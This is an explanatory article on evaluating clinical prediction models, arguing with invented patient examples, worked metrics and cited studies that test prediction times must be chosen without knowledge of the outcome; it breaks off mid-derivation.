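# Train-test mismatch in clinical prediction: why test data must be indexed without knowledge of outcomes

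## How a clinical prediction model is built and tested on old records

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will have some outcome, such as death in hospital or a heart attack within ten years. Some models are short scores that a doctor can add up on paper. Others run continuously inside the hospital's electronic record and raise an alarm when a patient's risk rises. Researchers publish thousands of models a year. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies, reports 381 prognostic models for covid-19 from the first 15 months of the pandemic alone.

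Before a new model is used on live patients, developers usually test it on the records of patients who have already gone home or died, comparing its predictions with what happened. Each record covers days or years, so someone must choose the moment in it at which to run the model. One common method is to find the outcome in the record and count back from it, for instance to 12 hours before an infection turned dangerous. Clinicians at the bedside can't do this because they don't yet know whether the outcome will occur, so the resulting score may not describe how the model performs in use. This problem is often hard to spot in a published paper, and recognizing it requires some knowledge of how a hospital stay becomes data.

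### From a hospital stay to rows in a table

Ruth Hale, an invented 71-year-old patient, arrives at hospital with a broken hip at 8 am on a Monday. Nurses measure her heart rate on arrival and then every six hours, at noon, 6 pm, midnight and 6 am. Doctors order blood tests at 9 am on Monday and at 5 am on each of the next three days. Her heart rate stays near 80 until Wednesday, then rises to 88 that evening, 92 at midnight, 98 at 6 am on Thursday and 112 at noon. The last reading worries a nurse, and at 1 pm a doctor orders more blood tests. The doctor takes blood to culture for bacteria at 4 pm and starts antibiotics that evening. Hale has sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. She recovers and goes home at 4 pm on Saturday, 128 hours after she arrived.

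The hospital's database stores this story as a long list of events. *LabTOP* (2025), a model that predicts laboratory results, represents each event by its time, type, code, value and unit. One line of Hale's list would hold Thursday noon, vital sign, the code for heart rate, 112, beats per minute.

No line in the list marks the start of sepsis, so researchers work it out afterwards. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, applied the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection together with failing organs. An infection counts as suspected when a culture is followed by an antibiotic within 72 hours, or an antibiotic is followed by a culture within 24. Organs count as failing when the patient's SOFA score rises by at least two points at some time from 48 hours before the suspicion to 24 hours after it. Hale's onset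 is set at the time of her culture, Thursday at 4 pm, hour 80 of her stay, but her record did not meet the definition until the antibiotics a few hours later and the organ results that night were added.

Many prediction methods need a table with one row per prediction, the same columns in every row, and a last column with the right answer. To make a row, the researcher first picks an *index time*, or prediction time, which is when the model runs. The model's inputs come from the *observation window*, the stretch before the index time. One patient may have two glucose readings in that window and another nine, so researchers usually summarize the readings with values such as the lowest, mean and highest. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) made 1,222 columns this way from the 12 hours before the index time. The *prediction window*, or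 horizon, is the stretch after the index time. The row gets the label 1 if the outcome falls inside this window and 0 otherwise.

If T is the index time, W the length of the observation window and H the length of the prediction window, the inputs come from [T − W, T) and the label from [T, T + H). *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for models that read bedside waveforms, adds a gap G, so that the label comes from [T + G, T + G + H). The gap leaves staff some time to act before the first event that counts. Whatever the lengths, nothing from T onwards may enter the inputs. *MEDS-Tab* (2024), a program for building these tables, pairs each label with the closest summary from before the prediction time, because a later one would carry information from the future.

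With both windows at 12 hours and no gap, Hale's row for hour 72 has a highest heart rate of 98 and the label 1, because the event at hour 80 falls between hours 72 and 84. If the model raises an alarm at hour 72, the *lead time*, the time between a correct warning and the event, is eight hours. Hale is a *case*, a patient who has the outcome, and patients without it are *controls*.

Published papers use these terms loosely. Lauritsen and colleagues use "lead time" to mean the gap G. In *Cerebra* (2026), a system for assessing dementia risk, the gap is called the "prediction window", and it is followed by a "label window" in which the diagnosis may fall. In *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, the "index time" of a patient with sepsis is the time of onset, and the model runs six hours earlier.

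### One stay, four index rules

An *index rule* is a method for choosing the index times. The table applies four such rules to Hale's stay, with both windows set to 12 hours. The table counts hours from admission.

| Index rule | Index times (hour) | Highest heart rate in the 12 hours before | Sepsis in the 12 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 12 hours after admission | 12 | 86 | no |
| Every 12 hours until onset | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72 | 86, 80, 82, 80, 88, 98 | no, no, no, no, no, yes |
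| At each order for blood tests | 1, 21, 45, 69, 77 | 86, 82, 82, 92, 112 | no, no, no, yes, yes |
| 12 hours before the event | 68 | 92 | yes |

A single prediction soon after admission suits decisions that staff make early. For nearly all its tasks, *PORTER* (2026), a model that works on hospital records, makes one prediction at 23:59 on the day of admission, and its test excludes stays in which the patient has by then died, gone home or already had the outcome. Hale's one row is negative because its window closes on Tuesday morning. The row would be positive if the window ran until discharge, as it does in most of the *PORTER* tasks.

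Running the model every 12 hours gives six rows, five of them negative. The rows stop at hour 72 because after onset there is nothing left to predict. Plate, van de Leur and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating repeated measurements into prediction models in the critical care setting*, call the observation window dynamic when it moves with repeated predictions like these, and static when it is fixed for a single prediction, such as the first 24 hours in intensive care. When predictions are repeated, patients with long stays contribute more rows. The sepsis test set of Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, holds 214,884 hours of data from only 726 patients, and they weight the rows so that each patient counts equally.

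Running the model at each blood test order produces five unevenly spaced rows. The row at hour 77 exists because a nurse was worried. Sherman and colleagues point out that an order suggests the clinician expects the value to have changed. The timing of these rows therefore partly reflects human judgement, which is fine if the hospital plans to run the model whenever someone orders a test.

Counting back 12 hours from onset leaves one positive row, at 4 a.m. on Thursday. The data then omit Monday, Tuesday and most of Wednesday, along with every moment when the right answer was "no sepsis in the next 12 hours".

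Software could apply the admission rule, the 12-hourly rule or the blood-test rule in real time, using only what is in the record at that moment. Choosing index times by such a rule is *outcome-independent indexing*. Counting back from onset is *outcome-dependent indexing*, because it requires knowing the later outcome or its timing. Researchers also call outcome-dependent indexing event-based, right-aligned or "fixed time to onset".

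### Where to put a patient who never has the event

Tom Birch, another invented patient, arrives at the same hour as Hale, never develops sepsis and goes home at hour 100. Three of the rules in the table apply to him unchanged, but the rule "12 hours before sepsis" picks out no moment in his stay. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem using a time axis that runs towards the event. A case is a known number of days from the event, while a control's place on the axis is unknown.

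So researchers make up a moment for Birch, and their methods differ. Lauritsen and colleagues gave patients without sepsis an "onset" at a random time in the stay. Sherman and colleagues, in a version of their test that predicted death 24 hours ahead, used discharge in place of death for survivors. Indexing Birch 12 hours before discharge would put him at hour 88, when he is nearly ready to leave. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* takes the midpoint of the stay or 12 hours after admission, whichever is later, subtracts six hours to get a stand-in for onset, and runs the model six hours before that, which is hour 38 for Birch.

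*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), which predicts cardiac arrest in hospital from clinical notes, uses a more elaborate method. Each case's index time is six hours before the arrest. Each control's index time is drawn at random from the times at which the cases had their arrests, provided it falls at least six hours before the control's discharge. This keeps controls' index times from clustering at the end of their stays, when patients tend to be well. The match is not exact, because six hours are subtracted from the arrest time for cases but not from the drawn time for controls. Like the other methods, this one can't be used without knowing in advance that the patient will turn out to be a control.

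Counting back from the event comes from older studies of risk factors, which picked people with and without a disease and then searched both groups' histories for a cause. That design is quick and cheap, and it makes use of every case when the disease is rare. Those studies aimed to explain the disease rather than predict it in new patients. Sherman and colleagues suspect that event-based indexing persists in prediction work because it was so common in the older studies.

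### Training, testing and four ways to score

Researchers divide the finished rows into a *training set*, from which the model learns, and a *test set*, on which they measure how well it predicts. The two should not share patients. If Hale's row for hour 60 were in the training set and her row for hour 72 in the test set, the model could do well partly because it had memorised Hale. Sherman and colleagues put a random quarter of admissions in the test set, kept every admission whole, and repeated the split 100 times. *Actionwave* also keeps all of a patient's visits in the same set. However, splitting by patient does not correct how index times were chosen. Both sets can still contain only rows whose index times were counted back from the event, or the two sets can follow different index rules.

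For each test row, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the patient's risk. Suppose a test set has five rows. Two are from patients who later developed sepsis, and the model scored them 0.8 and 0.4. The other three are from patients who did not, and it scored them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive row has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The positive row scored 0.8 ranks above all three negatives, and the positive row scored 0.4 ranks above every negative except the one scored 0.5. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

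*Positive predictive value* (PPV), also called precision, is the share of alarms that the event follows. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the alarm sounds three times here and the event follows twice, so the PPV is 0.67. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a model for ovarian tumours classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer, a PPV of 72%. The same test included 434 women with cancer, so the model's *sensitivity*, or recall, which is the share of women with cancer it classed as high risk, was 95%. PPV is calculated over the alarms, whereas sensitivity is calculated over the cases where the outcome occurred, which nobody can identify when the model runs.

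The *precision-recall area* summarises precision over all thresholds. A common approximation is the average of the precision at each positive row in the ranking. In the example, the positive rows are the first (precision 1) and the third (precision 2/3), so the average is 0.83. The AUROC has the same value here only by coincidence.

*Calibration* is how closely the estimated risks match how often the event occurs. About one in five rows with a score of 0.2 should turn out positive, and researchers usually check this by plotting observed risk against predicted risk. A cruder check divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the scores. The five scores add up to 2.0 and there were two events, so the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

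Now keep the model and the two positive rows as they are, but put ten copies of each negative row in the test set.

| Measure | 2 positive, 3 negative rows | 2 positive, 30 negative rows |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PPV, alarm above 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Precision-recall area expected from guessing | about 0.40 | about 0.06 |
| Observed / expected events | 1.0 | 0.22 |

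AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is, but the area under the precision-recall curve does. Statisticians disagree about which measure is more useful. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that when positives are scarce, the ROC curve can make a model's alarms look more reliable than they will be. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider AUROC misleading, since it measures only how well the scores separate patients with the outcome from those without it. They object to the precision-recall area because it varies with how common the outcome is and has no clear interpretation. They recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot and a measure of whether acting on the model does more good than harm.

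The AUROC stayed the same in the table only because the extra negatives were copies of the old ones. If the negative that scored 0.5 in the original five rows is replaced with an easier patient, whom the same model scores at 0.05, both positives outrank every negative and the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1. An index rule affects both how many negative rows a test set has and how easy they are.

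## The rule and the argument for it

If a test is meant to show how a model will perform on live patients, its index times should come from a rule that software could have followed in real time. An index rule is *admissible* for a test set if, at every time t, the record up to t is enough to decide whether to predict at t.

The rule "12 hours before sepsis", which picked out hour 68 of Ruth Hale's stay, is not admissible. To check this, we can imagine a second patient whose record matches Hale's entry for entry up to hour 68 but who never develops sepsis. Because the rule counts back from onset, it selects hour 68 for Hale but not for the second patient, although no one could tell the two apart at the time.

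In symbols, let R(t) be everything entered in the record by time t, and let d(t) be 1 if the rule calls for a prediction at t and 0 if it does not. The rule is admissible if d(t) = g(t, R(t)) for some fixed function g. Probability theory calls a single moment chosen in this way a *stopping time*. For example, the moment a gambler runs out of money is a stopping time, but the moment her winnings peak for the night is not, because she can learn that it was the peak only by playing on. A rule that calls for many predictions defines a series of stopping times. The function g may include a coin toss, provided the toss is unrelated to the patient's future.

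The phrase "entered by time t" matters because databases often file an event under a time before anyone knew about it. Hale's onset, for example, is dated some hours before her record met the definition of sepsis. Even the rule "predict at the onset of sepsis" is therefore inadmissible.

Researchers more often apply this kind of condition to a model's inputs. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from their activity in online courses, requires every input to be a function of the records up to the cutoff time t. It also requires researchers to remove later records before they compute any totals or averages, which could otherwise include those records. Admissibility extends the condition to the choice of t. Hale's row for hour 68 meets the condition on inputs but fails the one on t. All its inputs come from before hour 68, so checking the columns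 would reveal no problem, but the row is in the table only because of what happened at hour 80.

Sherman and colleagues rule out counting back from the outcome to choose test rows, but they allow it for training rows because outcomes are available in training.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A test on old records is meant to estimate how well a model will perform in use.
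2. In use, people or software choose the moments of prediction without knowing the outcome.
3. A model performs better at some moments than at others.

Researchers must therefore also choose the prediction times in the test data without using the outcome. Otherwise the test estimates performance at times that nobody on the ward can identify when the model is used.

We can also state this argument in terms of averages. Each row pairs inputs x with a right answer y. In use, the model f is run on some mix of rows, D, and we want to know its average error over that mix, E_D[error(f(x), y)]. A test set built with a different index rule gives the average over a different mix, Q. The two averages are equal for every possible model only if Q and D are the same. For example, if the model runs every 12 hours and predicts onset within the next 12 hours, its positive rows in use will fall anywhere from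 0 to 12 hours before onset. Counting back 12 hours from onset puts them all at exactly 12 hours and changes which negative rows are in the test.

#### Studies that are not after performance

The rule does not apply to research that makes no claim about how well a model predicts. A biologist studying how blood changes during the last day before sepsis has good reason to align patients' records by time of onset. Sherman and colleagues accept that models built on such data can uncover relationships between patients' measurements and their outcomes, and so help explain a disease. The rule does apply if the biologist's paper also reports how accurately, or how many hours ahead, a model predicts sepsis.

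Even a study of associations can go wrong if it covers only a short period before the outcome. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Lyme disease, which begins with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and later arthritis. The researchers who described the disease in the 1970s started from patients with arthritis. They established the rash as a warning sign, but not the bite, because it had happened earlier. A doctor relying on their findings would have had no reason to worry about a patient with a fresh bite.

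#### Moments that carry a suspicion

In the second premise, "outcome-independent" means chosen without knowledge of the future. An index time can meet this condition and still be statistically related to the outcome. The time of a test order, for example, reflects a clinician's worry, which may be well founded. The rule allows the time of Hale's order at hour 77 because the order was in the record as soon as the doctor made it, so a live system could have responded to it.

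Such suspicions can greatly change a test set. In one version of their sepsis data, Lauritsen and colleagues created a row only when staff calculated an early warning score, a bedside tally of vital signs. That version had one positive row for every 244 negative ones, compared with one for every 750 when the model ran every six hours. Every row in it had a heart rate, whereas 37% of the six-hourly rows lacked one. If staff will consult the model when they calculate the score, these are the right rows to test it on.

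A rule can also use plans that are already in the record. For example, "the evening before a scheduled operation" is admissible if the schedule has been recorded by then. If the hospital later cancels the operation, the row for that evening has to stay in the test set, because the model would have run.

Yuan and colleagues mention a study that completely rejected this reasoning and presented the alignment of patients by date of diagnosis as a strength of its method and a main reason it separated high-risk from low-risk patients so well. They reply that nobody can align patients this way until the diagnosis has been made, which is too late for the better separation to be useful. This reply seems decisive for any model meant to give a warning.

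#### Inputs that never change

The third premise is usually easy to accept. Sherman and colleagues point out that a patient about to go home will almost certainly have healthier readings than a patient about to die, so a test that uses only the ends of stays selects the easier examples. Hale's readings also show how much the choice of moment matters. An alarm set to sound when the highest heart rate of the past 12 hours exceeds 90 would be silent at hours 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 but sound at hours 68 and 72.

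A genotype, however, does not change over time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that temporal bias, the distortion that comes from observing cases at times chosen by their distance from the event, cannot arise in a model whose inputs never change. But such a model's estimate of risk also cannot rise as the disease approaches.

This exemption applies only when both the inputs and the label stay the same throughout the stay, and the label can change even when the inputs do not. Suppose a genetic score gives Hale a risk of 0.3. If the question is whether she will develop sepsis at any point in her stay, any hour before onset gives a positive row with a score of 0.3. If the question is whether she will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, testing every 12 hours gives five negative rows and one positive row, all with a score of 0.3, so the model cannot distinguish the positive row from the negative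 ones. Counting back from onset keeps only the positive row, which hides this weakness.

#### What follows from the premises

The premises also support a stronger requirement than admissibility, which is that researchers estimating performance in use should choose test times the same way the hospital will choose when to run the model. A test at hour 12 alone is admissible, but it measures the performance of a model that runs once, at hour 12. If the hospital runs the model every hour, the score is weak evidence about most of its predictions.

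An inadmissible rule could still produce the right score if it happened to yield the same mix of rows as live use. The only way to find out would be to build the admissible test set and compare the two, which would make the inadmissible one unnecessary. Without that comparison, the figures are hard to interpret. Lauritsen and colleagues say that the sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative rows on which the alarm stays silent) of their own count-back version have no clinical interpretation at a given alarm threshold.

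### Hard cases

Removing a row from a test set has the same effect as deciding not to predict at that moment, so the rule covers exclusions as well as index times. The table lists some common choices and, for those that break the rule, a close substitute that a live system could follow.

| Choice | Decidable at the time? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 12 hours after admission | yes | |
| Predict every 12 hours | yes | |
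| Predict at each test order | yes | |
| Predict at the last visit on record | no | predict on a fixed date, using the latest visit before it |
| Predict at a random hour of the stay | no | predict at each hour with a fixed chance |
| Drop stays shorter than 24 hours | no | begin predicting at hour 24 |
| Drop stays longer than 50 days | no | stop predicting at day 50 |
| Drop patients lost to follow-up | no | keep them and treat the outcome as unknown |

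#### Admission, regular intervals and test orders

For hospital patients, admission is the simplest starting point, since every patient has one and its time is recorded. Outside hospital, Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from a particular birthday, the first day of a month or some other well-defined event. Patients will be at different distances from their diagnosis on that date, as they would be if a clinic ran the model that day.

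Predicting every 12 hours is equally safe, provided the predictions stop at the right point. Hale's 12-hourly rows ended at hour 72, but a live system would have made another prediction at hour 84, because her organ results were not yet in. A strict test set includes the hour-84 row and stops only when the record first meets the definition. The researcher must then decide how to score an alarm that sounds after onset but before anyone has recognised the disease.

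A live system can also wait for a sign that a patient is getting worse before it starts making predictions. In another version of their data, Lauritsen and colleagues created rows only after a patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, rose above zero. That rule is admissible if the hospital can compute the score as results arrive.

The times when clinicians ordered a test are admissible index times, but they may be a poor guide to when clinicians will use the model. Sherman and colleagues, who tested a potassium model at order times, warn that clinicians may consult a model more often than they used to order the test.

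#### The last visit on record

A doctor seeing a patient doesn't know that the visit will be the last one in the database. For a case, the last visit before diagnosis may be the one at which the doctor noticed a lump and arranged a scan. For a control, it may be a routine check before a move to another city. A model can score well by telling these two kinds of visit apart. The same problem occurs within a single hospital stay. According to Lauritsen and colleagues, Khoshnevisan and colleagues (2018) built a model to predict septic shock a fixed time before onset, and used the last time stamp of the stay in place of onset for patients without shock.

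Test data can, however, use each patient's most recent visit before a fixed date. On 1 January, for example, a clinic can look up each patient's latest visit and run the model on it. The index time is then 1 January, not the day of the visit, and the prediction window must start on that date.

#### A random moment within the stay

Choosing one random hour between admission and discharge for each stay requires knowing the time of discharge, even though the choice seems fair because it ignores whether the patient is a case. Whether this does any harm depends on what happens to the rows afterwards.

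Suppose a ward has 100 patients. Ninety stay two days and go home. The other ten stay ten days and die on the tenth. A model runs once a day and predicts death within 24 hours. One test set has a row for every day of every stay, and another has one random day from each patient.

| | Every day of every stay | One random day per patient, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 280 | 100 |
| Positive rows | 10 (3.6%) | 1 (1.0%) |
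| Negative rows from patients who later die | 90 of 270 (33%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

The random draw depends on the length of the stay, which nobody can foresee, but it changes only the weights of the rows. Every row in the second test set also appears in the first, where a live system could have produced it. A given day from a ten-day stay has a one in ten chance of being drawn, and a given day from a two-day stay has a one in two chance. If the researcher weights each drawn row by the length of its stay, the random draw is a harmless shortcut, because the weighted sample matches the full set on average. Here the positive row counts ten times and the total comes to 280.

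Without the weights, the score describes the average patient instead of the average prediction. That can be reasonable to report, and Li and colleagues did something similar when they gave each patient in their sepsis test equal weight. But the unweighted share of true alarms is not the share that nurses on this ward would see, because positive rows are less than a third as common as they should be. AUROC may also change, because the hardest negative rows probably come from patients who are gravely ill but will live another day, and these rows have fallen from a third of the negatives to an eleventh.

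Choosing a random moment does the most harm when it is done only for the controls, as in the count-back data of Lauritsen and colleagues. Reweighting cannot make such data represent all the moments at which a model would run live, because the cases' other hours are missing. To draw a random sample that software could also draw live, a researcher can select each hour independently with a fixed probability, such as one in 24, and make a prediction at each selected hour. Longer stays then contribute more rows, as they would in use.

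Yuan and colleagues propose a related repair for case-control studies, in which researchers look back from each case's event by a random length of time instead of a fixed one. This samples the whole path from health to disease evenly if the longest look back, plus the observation window, exceeds the time the disease takes to develop. They illustrate this condition with Henry Whitehead's inquiry into the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Whitehead asked whether victims had drunk from the Broad Street pump in a period that reached back between one and ten days before their deaths. Cholera takes at most about five days to appear after infection, so the period was long enough. Typhoid can take 30 days, so the same questions would have missed many of the drinks that caused infection. The repair therefore depends on knowing how long the disease takes to develop, which Whitehead did not know. The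 researcher also still chooses the ratio of cases to controls, so the rows need weights to match how common the disease is.

#### Very short and very long stays

Lauritsen and colleagues excluded stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days. They acknowledge that nobody could apply this exclusion to live patients, and say they used it only because they did not intend to deploy the model. At hour 6 of a stay, staff do not know whether the patient will still be there at hour 24. A test set that includes hour 6 only for patients who stay at least 24 hours leaves out some of the healthiest patients, who are discharged sooner, and some of the sickest, who die sooner.

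The substitute in the table looks similar and avoids the problem. If the model makes its first prediction at hour 24, a patient who has left by hour 20 produces no row, and leaving that patient out requires no information about the future. Likewise, a model that stops making predictions at day 50 must still make them during the first 50 days of a 60-day stay.

#### Patients lost to follow-up

Checking a model that predicts heart attacks within a year requires a year of records after each prediction. Some patients move away after two months. Dropping them from the test data, though convenient, uses information that nobody had on the day of the prediction.

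Suppose the model flags 100 patients and 40 of them have a heart attack within the year. If 20 of those 40 move into nursing homes elsewhere and disappear from the records, and none of the other 60 do, only 80 patients have complete records, and 20 of them had heart attacks. The measured PPV is 25%, but the true PPV is 40%. If healthy patients were the ones who moved, the measured PPV would be too high.

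Choosing better index times doesn't help here, because the label is missing. Survival analysis, a family of methods that include patients for as long as their records last, can use the two months the clinic observed. Another option is to give extra weight to similar patients who stayed. In their usual forms, both methods assume that patients who leave have the same risk as patients with the same known characteristics who remain.

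*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) makes one admissible exclusion and one inadmissible one. It leaves out days whose prediction window would run into the next calendar year, which a grower can identify from the calendar. It also leaves out days for which a later disease label is missing, which the grower can't know in advance. This second exclusion does little more than reduce the amount of data if labels go missing for reasons unrelated to disease, but it distorts the test if growers stop inspecting the vines when they look healthy.

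### The same principle outside medicine

Admissibility is part of the broader machine learning principle that a test should reproduce the conditions in which people will use the model. Most writing on the subject calls violations *leakage*. *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman and colleagues, defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. One standard of legitimacy is the paper's "no time machine" condition, under which a model may use only information from before the target.

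Hale's row for hour 68 meets this condition if a researcher applies it only to the columns. Sometimes, though, the columns reveal the fault. Sherman and colleagues noticed that a risk tool for intensive care used length of stay as an input, a clear sign that its developers had worked backwards from the end of the stay.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. One group of errors is test sets not drawn from "the distribution of scientific interest", meaning the population the paper makes its claim about. Their example is a study that predicted autism after excluding borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its score was likely to be too high. Counting back from an outcome belongs in the same group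 because it selects moments in the way the autism study selected people.

The scheme also has a type called "temporal leakage", but this refers to testing a model on data older than its training data. A hospital could avoid that error by training on patients from 2020 and testing on patients from 2023, and still set the prediction times in both years by counting back from the outcome.

A similar problem arises when researchers test how well language models forecast world events. Waiting for the events takes months, so researchers pretend that it is an earlier date and ask questions whose answers are now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this selection can give the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test written in 2025 could include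 the question only if the answer was "no", and a forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. They recommend including a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer, so that its inclusion doesn't depend on the outcome. The safest test uses questions that are still open, although, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, each of these expires once its answer is known.

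Breaking the principle does not always change the result. *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage*, a post by a working data scientist, describes a company that divided its data into training and test sets at random. The data scientist suspected that it should have divided them by date. On the first data they examined, dividing by date made too little difference to justify the effort. On data for predicting the cost of auction lots, it was clearly better, and the data scientist took several months to work out why. Sellers tended to auction several nearly identical lots in quick succession and then never return, so a random division put nearly identical lots in both the training and test sets.

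## Choosing patients by outcome and choosing moments by outcome

Researchers can use the outcome to decide which patients to put in a test set, or to decide when to run the model on each patient. Papers often call both practices "case-control", but their effects are different. Choosing patients by outcome changes how many cases the test set contains, and a researcher who knows how common the disease is can correct for that. Running the model at moments chosen by outcome changes what the cases look like, and a researcher can't correct for that if the test set contains no other moments.

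### Choosing patients

Suppose a laboratory has stored blood from 100,000 people, 200 of whom later developed a rare cancer. Testing all the blood for a new marker would be expensive, so the laboratory tests the 200 cases and 200 controls chosen at random from the other 99,800 people. Half the people tested developed the cancer, compared with 0.2% of the original 100,000.

Bayes' rule shows how this changes an estimate of risk. Let π be the share of cases in the population. Let f₁(x) be how often the inputs take the value x among cases, and f₀(x) how often they do among controls. For a person with inputs x, the odds of being a case are

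odds(x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The laboratory keeps each case with probability s₁ and each control with probability s₀, without looking at x. The inputs of the cases it keeps therefore still follow f₁, and those of the controls still follow f₀. Only the numbers of people change, so the odds in the sample are

sample odds(x) = [s₁π / s₀(1 − π)] × [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = (s₁ / s₀) × odds(x).

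Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

ln(sample odds) = ln(odds) + ln(s₁ / s₀).

The last term is the same for everyone. Here s₁ is 1 and s₀ is about 0.002, so a person with even odds in the sample has odds of 1 to 499 in the population. Logistic regression, a common prediction method, estimates the log odds as a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The extra term changes only the intercept. According to lecture notes from the University of Chicago, data sampled by outcome can therefore be used to estimate the weights but not the intercept.

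The derivation shows that AUROC depends only on f₁ and f₀, so this kind of sampling does not change it, as long as the sampling does not use the inputs. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a review of 22 studies, incorrectly lists AUROC among the measures that depend on how common the disease is.

Calibration and PPV do depend on π. To correct a logistic model, a researcher adds ln[π / (1 − π)] to the intercept and subtracts ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of cases in the sample. *Algorithm for pre-emptive glycopeptide treatment in patients with haematologic malignancies* studied a bloodstream infection found in 5% of these patients, and added ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94. This is the full correction when a sample has as many cases as controls. The correction turns a sample risk of 90% into a real risk of 32%. Any error in the estimate stays the same size on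 the log-odds scale, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, but may grow or shrink as a probability.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, used data from 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. They drew hundreds of samples, each with all 289 cases and one to four controls per case. In a typical one-to-one sample, a blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 271 cases and 178 controls, giving an uncorrected positive predictive value (PPV) of 60%. But each control in that sample stands for 3.48 controls in the full group, so the corrected PPV is 271 / (271 + 3.48 × 178), or 30%, the same as in the full group. This correction requires knowing how many controls the full group contained, so the PPV cannot be calculated when cases and controls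 come from hospital files and nobody knows how many similar patients there were.

The derivation also assumes that every control is equally likely to enter the sample. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested a breast cancer risk model on samples that violated this assumption. For each case, they drew controls from people still under observation and free of cancer when that case was diagnosed. People with long follow-up had more chances to be selected, so the controls no longer followed f₀.

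| Measure | Full cohort | Sample, unweighted | Sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index (a form of AUROC that allows for follow-up time) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Observed / expected events | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |

Each weight in the last column is the inverse of a person's probability of selection. Weighting can correct for quite complicated sampling, but only if everyone had some chance of being selected.

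### Choosing moments

When test moments are chosen by counting back a fixed time from the outcome, most moments in a case's record can't be selected. Let u be the time left before the event, and let f₁(x | u) be the distribution of inputs among cases at that time. In use, a model makes predictions for cases at many values of u, so the relevant distribution is the average of f₁(x | u) over those values. Testing only at 12 hours before the event replaces this average with f₁(x | 12 hours).

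Yuan and colleagues' theory of temporal bias concerns events that people approach gradually. Future cases resemble controls at first, then diverge from them at varying speeds until the event happens. The model's inputs show only imperfectly how far each person has progressed. Temporal bias arises when a study observes cases unevenly along this path, and the bias is larger when the inputs change more along the way. The theory excludes events that occur at random, since no model could predict them. Yuan and colleagues compare temporal bias to selection bias, but it concerns when a study observes people rather than whom it includes, so even careful matching of cases and controls by age, sex and hospital doesn't prevent it.

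Other writers use "temporal bias" differently. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for instance, applies the term to the use of out-of-date training data.

#### A marker that rises before onset

Suppose a blood marker follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in controls. In cases, the standard deviation is also 1, but the mean rises evenly from 0 to 3 over the ten days before onset. With u days to go, the mean is

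m(u) = 3 × (1 − u / 10).

The AUROC on a given day is the probability that a random case has a higher value than a random control. The case's value minus the control's is normal with mean m and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(m / √2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Days before onset | Mean in cases | AUROC |
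|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.98 |

If researchers read every case 12 hours before onset, they report an AUROC of 0.98. Now suppose doctors want to know whether onset will come within ten days, and they may ask on any of those days. Each value of m between 0 and 3 is then equally likely, and the AUROC is the average of Φ(m / √2) over that range:

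AUROC = (1/3) ∫₀³ Φ(m / √2) dm.

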